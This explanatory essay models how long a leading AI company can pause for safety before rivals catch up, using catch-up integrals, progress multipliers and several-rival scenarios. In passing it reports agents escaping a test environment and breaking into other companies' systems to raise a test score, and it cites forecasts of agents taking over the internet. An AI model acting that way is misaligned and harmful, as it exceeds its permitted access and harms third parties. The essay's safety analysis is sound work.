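# Catch-up time and capability gap when an AI leader pauses for safety

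## What a lead, a gap and a pause are

A pause for safety is a period in which an AI company stops making its models more capable and works on making them safe. How long a leading company can pause without losing its lead depends on its competitors, who keep working. This has become harder to judge now that AI systems do a good part of the research behind the next AI systems, because a company only a few months ahead may have made years of ordinary progress in those months.

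Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. For those three months, its AI systems have done so much of its research that it has advanced ten times as fast as its staff would alone. If it stops today, how long will the rival take to catch up?

We can measure the company's lead in calendar time or in research progress. The rival's best model today is about as good as the one the company had three months ago, so the company is three months ahead. In those three months the company worked at ten times the unassisted pace, so it is also ahead by thirty months of ordinary research. The question is about what the rival does from now on, and neither figure measures that.

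### Measuring a head start

The three months are the leader's *calendar lead*, which is how long ago the leader was at the level the rival has now. If the rival finishes a model on 1 December that matches one the leader had on 1 September, the calendar lead is three months.

The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between the two companies at one moment, measured on a stated scale. A common scale is the length of software task a model can complete on its own, measured by how long the task would take a human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's account of how the company uses its own models in research, reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead has a model that can complete tasks about twice as long as its rival's can.

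Another scale is the *research-year*, the AI progress that researchers would make in one year without help from AI. If an unassisted team would have needed two years to get from model A to model B, the models are two research-years apart, however long the work actually took. Once every laboratory uses AI, nobody can observe a research-year directly, so someone has to estimate how long an unassisted team would have taken, and estimates differ a lot.

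The *progress multiplier*, which converts calendar time into research-years, is how many times faster research progresses with AI help than without. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures it as the number of weeks of research without AI that would match one week with it. At a multiplier of ten, the thirteen weeks in the example equal 130 weeks of research without AI, or 2.5 research-years. This measure counts only better algorithms and data and holds computing power roughly fixed, so a company that is also buying more chips progresses faster than its multiplier alone would suggest. The multiplier also varies between developers and over time. The leader's could be ten while the rival's is four because the rival has weaker models to help it.

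*Catch-up time* is how long the rival takes, after the leader stops, to reach the leader's level. If the leader stops on 1 December and the rival gets there on 1 May, the catch-up time is five months. A company planning a pause wants to know this number, which writers often call a "lead" as well. In Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future, the rivals of a fictional leading company are "3–9 months behind", which is a calendar lead. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a cautious company in front, assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months and explains it as the time within which competitors will overtake, which is much closer to a catch-up time. A calendar lead and a catch-up time may be equal, but that needs an argument.

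### How AI speeds up AI research

Building a frontier model involves writing a lot of code, running experiments, and deciding which experiments are worth running. AI has taken over these jobs to very different degrees, and the figures Anthropic published about its own work give a fair idea of how much of each job AI does.

Automation has gone furthest in coding. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the best internal model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks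 that estimate is also somewhat high.

The next job is running experiments. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold on the same task. A human still set the goal and the measure of success.

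The evidence on proposing ideas is more mixed. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and let them design every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In another test, researchers looked at 129 moments where a colleague had chosen a poor next step, and asked models for a better one. The best model beat the human choice 64% of the time. On a second set of 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

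None of these figures is a progress multiplier. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit how much faster the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes up half of each research cycle, even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI better than the best human programmers would make coding about 100 times faster but AI research only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, argue over the results and decide what to try next. Human code review has already become a new bottleneck at Anthropic because there is so much more code to review.

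The speed-up can still compound, because better models make research faster and faster research brings the next models sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to happen mostly through software, since a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. But improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Their forecast tries to account for both effects. It assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimates how long each later step would take people working without AI.

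| AI system | Progress multiplier | Research time to the next level, humans only (median) | Date reached (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

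Each step is much harder than the one before, but the multiplier also rises steeply, so the steps take four, four and five months. In this forecast, a developer one full step ahead therefore always has a calendar lead of four or five months, but its capability gap is about 4 research-years at the first step, 19 at the second and 95 at the third. These numbers are not very reliable. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they rest substantially on intuitive judgment, and their 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million. But whatever the exact figures, a lead of the same few months represents more progress when the multiplier is higher.

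Present multipliers are far lower. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied the company from the inside, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic now progresses about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this a multiplier of about 1.7. At that rate a three-month lead holds about five months of unassisted research, and it hardly matters which figure describes the lead. A multiplier of ten is still hypothetical, but it may not be for long. The same forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the second row of the table, in 2027 unless someone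 deliberately slows progress.

### Stopping, wholly or in part

In a *full pause*, the leader stops all work that makes its models more capable but continues its safety work. For example, a company might cancel its training runs, close its capability experiments and move the researchers who ran them to safety work. In a *partial pause*, the leader stops one activity while other capability research continues. One example is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November 2026, to its next model's pretraining, which is the long first stage of training.

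A *waiting period* is a narrower kind of restraint: for a fixed time after training, a company may not use a new model for research that improves later models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, and Anthropic has committed to 14. As Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, research doesn't stop in the meantime. It carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

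These differences matter because public discussion uses "pause", "slowdown" and "pacing" loosely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay behind both of Anthropic's measures, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for going slowly enough to be safe. The three-months-ahead company in the example has stopped completely, which is more drastic than the pacing the essay argues for.

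### Why a leader would stop, and why rivals limit the stop

Safety work takes time that a fast-moving company doesn't otherwise have. It includes alignment, the effort to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, and security, especially protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. It also includes testing, which can't fully begin until the model exists.

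Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting more of this time now. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. The other is an incident that OpenAI disclosed that July, in which a group of its agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, to raise their score on a security test. Amodei worries that more capable agents that are no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study, but that an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk.

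Others think the safety work would take longer. Rodriguez and Cox, writing about Kokotajlo's views, describe alignment as probably solvable, but not in three months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If either is right, a leader three months ahead could finish the work before being caught only if its catch-up time were much longer than its calendar lead.

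Rivals limit how long the leader can pause, because the leader's caution protects people only while its models are the most capable. Anthropic says of its own position that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front, and that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The *danger threshold* is the capability at which a rival's AI could itself cause a catastrophe if built without adequate safety work. If an AI that can run cyberattacks across the whole internet is past that threshold, a rival one training run away from such a system is close to it, regardless of how capable the leader's models are.

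Many people inside the companies feel this pressure. In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported its signature count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the count later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories write that the world may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum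 grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials also fear giving up the frontier to China.

This is good evidence of what people at the leading companies believe about their competitors. It doesn't show how fast a competitor would close a given gap, which heavily affects how much safety work a leader can do if it pauses alone. The *usable safety margin* is the amount of safety work a leader can complete before a rival's progress forces it to resume or makes the pause pointless. If the leader has to resume after ten weeks and a thorough audit of a model takes two weeks, its margin is five audits. The margin is measured in work rather than time because AI can speed up safety research as well.

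### Two intuitions about the same lead

A leader that pauses stops some of the work that widens its gap. A large gap therefore may not allow as long a pause as intuition suggests, even for a company 2.5 research-years ahead, which has done an enormous amount that its rival has not. Some writers expect self-improving AI to make a lead permanent, but they are describing a leader that keeps going. RAND, the American research institute, describes a "decisive economic advantage" in which AI capability, its use in the economy and reinvestment reinforce one another until followers can no longer catch up.

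A follower may also be able to skip some of the leader's steps. Parker Whitfill imagines OpenAI using each model to train the next, up to a GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train a GPT-9, and takes the lead without having paid to develop the models in between. This would be an extreme case of *spillover*, the progress a rival makes because of the leader's work, whether through publication, imitation, hiring or theft. The follower would need to be able to use GPT-8 for research, which the leader would presumably try to prevent.

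The other intuition, more common in practice but often unstated, is that a three-month lead allows a three-month pause. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that six weeks is a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland compares the many years of slowdown that safety would need with the American lead over China, finds the lead nowhere near long enough, and concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Both compare the length of a stop directly with the length of a lead. Before the current acceleration, *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, already counted every month of lead as a gain for safety.

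For the company in the example, the first intuition suggests a pause of up to thirty months and the second a pause of three months. A safety team would plan very differently for each. Both intuitions rest on an assumption about how fast the rival will repeat the leader's recent progress, and the example so far doesn't establish that speed.

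## How long a stopped leader stays ahead

After the leader stops, its rival still has to close the whole capability gap. The calendar lead is the time the leader took to cover that same gap. The rival therefore catches up in exactly that time if it moves through every level as fast as the leader did, later if it is slower, and sooner if it is faster.

### One gap, two crossing times

Let C stand for capability, in research-years. Let v_L(C) be how fast the leader was progressing when it was at level C, in research-years per calendar year, and v_F(C) how fast the follower will progress when it gets there. Now cut the gap into small steps of size dC. Each step took the leader dC/v_L(C) years and will take the follower dC/v_F(C) years. Adding up the steps between the follower's present level and the leader's gives two integrals over the same range:

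calendar lead = ∫ dC / v_L(C)

catch-up time = ∫ dC / v_F(C)

If the follower moves at a constant fraction of the leader's speed at every capability level, the catch-up time is the calendar lead divided by that fraction. A follower half as fast takes twice the calendar lead to catch up. If the fraction varies, slow and fast stretches can cancel out. The catch-up time can exceed the calendar lead only if the follower is slower than the leader was on at least part of the gap.

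The two companies' speeds should be compared at the same capability level, which they reach on different dates. In the running example, the leader was at its rival's present level three months ago, when it had weaker models to help it and may well have been slower than it is now. When progress is accelerating, a company that is behind will usually be slower than the leader at the same moment, even if it is repeating the leader's path exactly. That difference in speed does not by itself add to the catch-up time.

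In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo corrected his own earlier argument, which had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in clock time. (DSA, or decisive strategic advantage, is a lead large enough to take over the world.) He compares two companies to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first. If the first car could stop instantly, the second would reach it three seconds later, however far apart they were by then.

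A lag of a year or two can leave an AI company far behind in capability. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on the AI 2027 scenario by one of its writers, puts the best open-source models a year or two behind the leading companies, and the scenario's intelligence explosion takes only a year or two. When the leaders pass human level, the open models are therefore only somewhat better than the best models were at the start of the explosion. That gap is enormous, but an open developer that could repeat the leaders' path at their speed would still cross it in a year or two.

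The company in the running example, which worked at ten times the unassisted pace, is 2.5 research-years ahead. How long it stays ahead after stopping depends on the rival's average speed across that gap. The speeds below are hypothetical round numbers.

| Rival's average speed across the gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 10 research-years per year | 3 months |
| 5 | 6 months |
| 2 | 15 months |
| 1 | 30 months |

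If the rival is as fast as the leader was, a three-month lead allows a three-month pause (first row). The lead allows a thirty-month pause only if the rival crosses the entire gap without any help from AI (last row). A rival averaging twenty research-years per year, faster than the leader was, would catch up in only six weeks.

Average speed here means total distance divided by total time, so slow stretches count for more than fast ones. Suppose the rival closes half the gap at a speed of 1 and the other half at 19. At the mean of those speeds, 10, closing the gap would take 3 months, but it takes almost 16, because the slow half alone takes 15. A hard problem that the leader solved quickly and the rival can't solve could therefore keep the leader ahead for longer than a general difference in speed would suggest.

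The result doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose a critic thinks the companies in the example are five research-years apart, twice the distance assumed here. On the critic's scale, both companies also move twice as fast, so each takes as long as before to cover the distance. People disagree a lot about how many research-years separate two models, but they don't have to settle that to use this result, as long as they agree on how the rival's speed compares with the leader's at the same level.

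### Why the rival's present speed misleads

Dividing the capability gap by the rival's current rate of progress gives the catch-up time only if that rate stays constant.

Suppose instead that speed doubles with every research-year gained, so that a company at level C progresses at 2^C research-years per year. The leader has stopped at C = 3 and the follower is at C = 0. These numbers are again invented, to make the acceleration easy to see. Integrating 1/2^C from 0 to 3 gives (1 − 1/8)/ln 2, or 1.26 years, so the leader took about 15 months to get from C = 0 to C = 3. The table breaks down the time, in months, for three different followers.

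| Part of the gap | Same curve as the leader | Half the leader's speed at each level | Frozen at its present speed of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 to 1 | 8.7 | 17.3 | 12 |
| C = 1 to 2 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 12 |
| C = 2 to 3 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 12 |
| Whole gap | 15.1 | 30.3 | 36 |

When the leader stops, it is moving eight times as fast as the follower on the same curve, but the follower catches up in 15 months. The shortcut of dividing the gap by the follower's current speed gives 3 ÷ 1 = 3 years. For the half-speed follower, it gives six years instead of the correct two and a half. Both estimates are 2.4 times too long because they ignore the speed the follower gains on the way. Dividing by the leader's final speed of 8 is no better, since it gives four and a half months, which is too short.

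The shortcut's error grows with the gap. If the leader had gone on to C = 6 before stopping, the shortcut would give a lead of six years, but a follower on the same curve would need 17 months, only two more than before. On this curve, an equal follower closes any gap, however large, within about 17.3 months. That exact ceiling exists only because the formula lets speed rise without limit, which no real research process can do. But whenever progress accelerates, a follower spends most of its catch-up time on the early, slow part of the gap, so the research-years a leader adds just before stopping delay an equal rival only a little.

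Dividing the gap by the follower's present speed can also underestimate the catch-up time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following AI power, where the follower makes most of its present progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, fewer of those ideas are left to absorb, so the follower slows down. In the simplest version of the model, a follower keeping pace six months behind a leader that halts can need 12 months to catch up, while the division gives six.

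A better guide is whether the calendar lead has been growing or shrinking. If a rival spent the last six months making progress that had taken the leader five, it moved at five-sixths of the leader's speed over the same levels, and the calendar lead grew by a month, say from three months to four. If that ratio holds across the remaining gap, the catch-up time is 4 ÷ (5/6), or 4.8 months. A constant calendar lead means the rival has been as fast as the leader was at the same levels. This method still extrapolates from levels the rival has already passed. The leader's papers and products may have helped the rival there, and it will no longer get that help.

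Once a pause begins, the calendar lead is no longer a good measure of how far ahead the leader is. If a rival three months behind repeats the leader's path exactly, the calendar lead stays at three months until the last day of the pause, because the leader passed each level three months before the rival. But the capability gap shrinks from the first day.

The derivation shows which speed matters but gives no value for it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis of benchmark results, draws the same distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and warns that the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the rival's compute, talent and help from AI. The integrals also treat progress as smooth, but models come out every few weeks or months. A rival that releases a model a week before its predicted catch-up date may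 stay slightly behind until its next release, or it may pass the leader immediately.

### What makes a rival slower or faster at the same level

Two companies at the same capability level have equally good AI models to help with research, so model quality can't explain why one advances faster than the other at that level. The difference could come from computing power, the quality of their staff and data, or what each can learn from others.

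With less compute, a company can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of its AI researchers. Estimates of how much this slows its research differ. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute would move at half the speed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The paper notes that this result depends on a contestable assumption that rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that such an explosion is possible because smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. When the AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra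 compute, most said somewhat faster. The more research depends on compute, the longer a leader can pause before a rival with less compute catches up.

A follower with weaker staff than the leader would choose worse experiments and take longer to notice when one goes wrong. This probably matters less as AI takes over more of those decisions. Worse data could matter for longer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the RAND report on self-reinforcing leads, includes a loop in which wide use of a company's AI produces data that improves the AI, and another in which the income from that use pays for more hardware. A leader that stops research but keeps its customers could keep benefiting from both. A follower with few customers could advance more slowly than the leader did at the same level, even with equally good models and researchers.

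Other differences favour the follower. One is that it reaches each level of capability later, when chips are better and cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to better hardware and algorithms. They still expect developers that spend heavily to stay ahead, because the same improvements let those developers build more capable models. A leader gives up that advantage during a full pause.

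Gan's formula for a follower that doesn't copy shows how much this can matter. It assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity every twelve. If the follower is L months of full-speed progress behind, and κ is its research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, then

catch-up time in months = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / κ)

For a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader, the formula gives a catch-up time of 4.4 months. This is less than six months because the follower has more chips at each capability level than the leader had at that level. With half the leader's compute, the follower needs six months, because that is how much compute the leader had six months ago. With a quarter it needs eight months, and with a sixteenth a little over thirteen. Under this formula, having a sixteenth of the compute only about triples the catch-up time.

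Because compute grows, a follower can also close the same gap faster if it starts later. In Gan's main scenario, where the follower does copy, both powers agree to stop and neither advances. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits two years, the gap is the same but it needs only 5.74 months, because it starts with many more chips.

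A follower can also learn from the leader's work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that catching up may be easier than pioneering, because the frontier shows the general direction for improvement. A rival that knows which approach worked can skip some of the failed ones the leader had to try. How much this helps depends on how much the leader reveals.

Finally, the follower may be able to rent better AI models for its research than the leader had at the same stage. When the leader was at level C, its best model was also at level C, but a rival at that level now may be able to use the leader's later models, as Whitfill imagines. Commenters replied that the leader could keep its best models internal, or limit how much outsiders can use them, since automated research takes a lot of computing. Dependence on the leader can also slow a rival down. *America First*,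 an essay on whether the US could pace AI alone, speculates that if Chinese developers rely on public American models, they may slow when those models do.

### A leader that slows without stopping

Few proposals involve stopping completely and indefinitely. Lifland recommends pausing early to allow time for negotiations with China and, only if those fail, resuming development "as slowly as possible without losing". The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how slow that can be.

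If both companies move at constant speeds, the catch-up time is the gap divided by the difference between the rival's speed and the leader's. With the gap of 2.5 research-years and a rival averaging 5 research-years per year, a leader that stops has six months before the rival catches up. If it continues at 1 research-year per year, it has seven and a half months; at 2.5, it has a year; and at 4, it has two and a half years. If the leader moves at 5 or more, the rival never catches up. But a leader that keeps moving also builds stronger models, and its safety researchers have to deal with those too. At 2.5 research-years per year, the leader advances another 2.5 research-years before the rival draws level.

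Slowing down instead of stopping gains the leader much less time when the rival is accelerating. In the example where speed is 2^C, if the leader slows from 8 research-years per year to 1, a rival on the same curve catches up after about 16 and a half months, compared with 15 if the leader stops. The leader gains less than six weeks by adding almost one and a half research-years of capability, because the rival is moving so fast by the time it gets close.

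Copying makes it easier for a slow leader to stay ahead. A rival that is about to catch up has almost nothing left to copy, so the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by matching the speed of the rival's own research. Gan proves this for constant speeds. In the main scenario, the rival's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level and date. The leader normally devotes half its compute to capability research, but could keep its lead forever with 0.86% of its compute. If it devotes only 0.5%, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months.

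However, a leader near that minimum is in a weak position. Its gap shrinks whenever it progresses more slowly than the rival, copying included, and so does the length of time it could later stop completely before being caught. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research, and its catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 4.5. At the bare minimum, it falls almost to zero. The leader is then still ahead, but the rival would catch up almost immediately if the leader stopped for any reason, including a newly discovered safety problem.

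A leader that lets its rival overtake it can still win the race. In the same scenario, the leader waits three years while the rival advances and passes it. After restarting, the leader is still first to reach an AI better than human experts in every scientific field, in month 39.6, because its chips have accumulated during the wait and it is still much faster than the rival at the same level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, describes the general effect that a company that slows or pauses reaches every later level with more compute. This is reassuring only if nothing irreversible happens while the rival is ahead. Using catch-up time as the measure also assumes that the leader's stopping level is the one that matters, but a rival could cross the danger threshold before reaching that level.

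### Several rivals

A leader that pauses stays ahead only until the first rival catches up, and that may not be the rival closest behind it. Suppose one company is 2.5 research-years behind and will average 2 research-years of progress per year. It will catch up in 15 months. Another is 4 research-years behind but has far more compute and will average 8 research-years per year, so it will catch up in six months. The leader can therefore pause for at most six months before losing its lead, because of a company that would look like the smaller threat on any ranking of current models.

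Nobody knows these speeds exactly, so having more rivals makes it more likely that at least one catches up early. If five companies each had a 20% chance of catching up within six months, and those chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real companies buy similar chips and read the same papers, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The true figure would therefore be between 20% and 67%.

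It can also be unclear which rival will catch up first. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projected when two Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a broad capability index if their trends continued. The central date was 23 December for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai. But Z.ai's 90% range was wider and began earlier, on 24 October rather than 7 November. A leader that watched only Moonshot because of its earlier central date could therefore have missed Z.ai catching up first.

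This also affects how much time a leader gains by persuading its closest rival to join the pause. If that rival would catch up in six months and the next in 15, the agreement gives the leader nine more months, but it gives only one more if the next rival would catch up in seven.

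## How much safety work the time buys

Catch-up time limits how long a leader can pause, but even when AI systems do most of the safety research, as Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out, it matters how much time they have. A pause allows roughly this much work:

safety work = length of the pause × speed-up of safety research

During a full pause, the leader builds no better models, so any speed-up in safety research comes from the models it already has. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival that repeats its path at the same speed. It can then pause for three months before the rival catches up, whatever capability level it stops at. If its models double the speed of safety research, its researchers can use those three months to do work that would take six months without AI. If the models make the research ten times as fast, they can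 do thirty months of work.

That is true only if safety research speeds up as much as other AI research, and it may well not. Companies can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as making code run faster, and customers pay for those skills. Much of safety research is harder to mark because it requires judgments such as whether results from a model deliberately trained to deceive would hold for one that became deceptive by accident. In their roadmap for a cautious leader, Greenblatt and Larsen note that if models stay comparatively bad at such judgments, AI may be speeding up capability research enormously by the time it can take over safety research.

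People also have to check the work. If human review limits the speed-up to threefold, a three-month pause that starts when AI could otherwise speed up research tenfold yields nine research-months instead of thirty. In practice, review would start to slow the work well before the speed-up reached any limit. The last column below assumes that a third of the work always takes human time and that AI speeds up only the rest. All figures are research-months from a three-month pause.

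| Speed-up of the work AI does | No human limit | Review caps the total at 3x | A third of the work stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 300 | 9 | 8.8 |

When people are the bottleneck, making review easier adds more research time than improving the models. If the human share of the work fell from a third to a sixth, speeding up the rest tenfold would yield 12 research-months. If the share stayed at a third, even a hundredfold speed-up would yield fewer than nine.

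A pause also frees computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on capability research. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, this other research would go about 1.7 times as fast. Moving the whole 64% to it would make it about four times as fast, if people could keep up with the results.

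### When to stop

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, argues that by default the leader should pause only when its models reach the lowest level of capability at which they could take over AI research and technical safety research from humans. The models don't have to be trustworthy when the pause begins, because the purpose of the pause is to make them trustworthy. The company then hands over to them nearly all the work of building safe successors and deciding strategy. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise recommends handing over to models only slightly more capable than the minimum needed.

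A leader that can pause for only a few months should wait until its AI helpers are good, mainly because better helpers speed up research more, so each month of pause produces more of it. Researchers can also learn more from a system close to the ones they worry about than from a much weaker one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that safety research probably progresses fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can test it.

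Greenblatt and Larsen advise the leader against going even further to get better helpers, because they expect human understanding to limit the research by then. The company would have to hold smarter models back until people had understood their work, so it would get no more research out of them, and the models would be harder to control.

The roadmap makes exceptions for stopping earlier and for going further. The leader should consider stopping earlier if it can't keep its models under control up to the handover level, although Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of that risk in exchange for more time later. A leader with poor security may also do better to slow down early. If its rival advances mainly by stealing its models and methods, the rival will slow down too, and the leader loses almost none of its lead. Going further makes sense if the models' ability is what limits safety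 research, or if the company has an alignment method it trusts at higher capability levels.

A large lead is another reason to stop early, because the leader can pause more than once. If it has 12 months and spends six at a twofold research speed-up and six in a later stop at tenfold, it gets 72 research-months, compared with 120 if it saves all 12 for the later stop. If review caps the speed-up at threefold, the totals are 30 and 36. Stopping early then reduces the total by only a sixth, which is a small loss if it makes the next stage of development safer.

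The default also assumes that catastrophe before the handover level is fairly unlikely. Whether the default is right depends on how much danger the leader adds by continuing. Suppose that stopping at twofold, with six research-months of safety work, leaves a 40% chance of later catastrophe, and that stopping at tenfold, with thirty research-months, leaves 25%. Continuing is then worthwhile if it adds less than a 20% chance of catastrophe on the way. But if review caps the later stop at nine research-months, and each research-month still cuts the risk by the same proportion, the chance of later catastrophe only falls to about 38%. Continuing must then add less than about 3% to be worthwhile. These percentages are invented, but they show that the case for stopping late depends heavily on human review keeping up.

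It also relies on the company recognising when to stop. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that real companies will pass the handover level without stopping, and gradually lose track of the work as it becomes too fast for them to follow. Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez, calls a unilateral last-minute pause a "terrifying path", even though the better ending of *AI 2027* depends on one.

### Ending the pause in time

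The leader can't spend all of its catch-up time on the pause. In the roadmap, the AIs that take over need some of that time to build safe successors while staying ahead of less careful competitors, or to find a way to delay those competitors, for example through a deal. A company that planned to stay in charge would also need time to restart its training runs and test the results. If the leader keeps one of the three months in reserve, the thirty research-months in the running example become twenty.

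If the leader waits so long that its AIs can't finish the job in the time left, it has to train stronger ones. Training them uses up more of the remaining time, so even the stronger AIs may not be strong enough to finish.

The capability gap is a poor guide to how much time is left. In the example where speed is 2^C, the leader stops at C = 3, and a follower on the same curve needs 15.1 months to get there from C = 0. After 12 months the follower is at C = 1.7, so more than 40% of the gap is still open, but only about a fifth of the leader's time is left.

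A pause also loses its point once a rival reaches the danger threshold, which may be below the level where the leader stopped. So the usable pause is

usable pause = (catch-up time or time until a rival reaches the danger threshold, whichever is shorter) − reserve

If the threshold is at C = 2, the follower reaches it after (1 − 1/4)/ln 2 years, or about 13 months. The table adds a three-month reserve and shows how many research-months of safety research fit into each period. The leader's models speed up capability research eightfold at C = 3, and the third column assumes they do the same for safety research.

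| The leader pauses until | Months | Safety work at 8x | Safety work capped at 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival catches up | 15.1 | 121 | 45 |
| The rival reaches the danger threshold | 13.0 | 104 | 39 |
| Three months before the threshold | 10.0 | 80 | 30 |

The threshold shortens the leader's time for safety work by only two months here, although it is a third of the way down from the leader's level to the rival's starting level, because the rival closes the last third of the gap so quickly. If the rival advanced at a constant speed, the leader would lose five months out of fifteen. With a threshold at C = 1, it would lose more than six months even on the accelerating curve, and if the rival is already past the threshold, no pause by the leader alone can come in time. If the threshold is above the leader's level, say at C = 4, the rival reaches it after about 16 months, a month after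 catching up. A leader that cares more about safety than about its position could use that month too.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, but some people have estimated when AI could do serious damage. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that counts as the threshold and the estimate is right for the leading companies, a rival three months behind on the same path would reach it between June and December 2027. A pause by the leader would not change those dates unless it also slowed the rival.

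### What each length of pause might achieve

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts responses to this risk by how much political will they need. More political will allows more time for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety | What it might achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled rise in capability |
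| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | A quick and possibly "janky" handover to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Some safety research on limited compute, and perhaps a plausibly safe handover |

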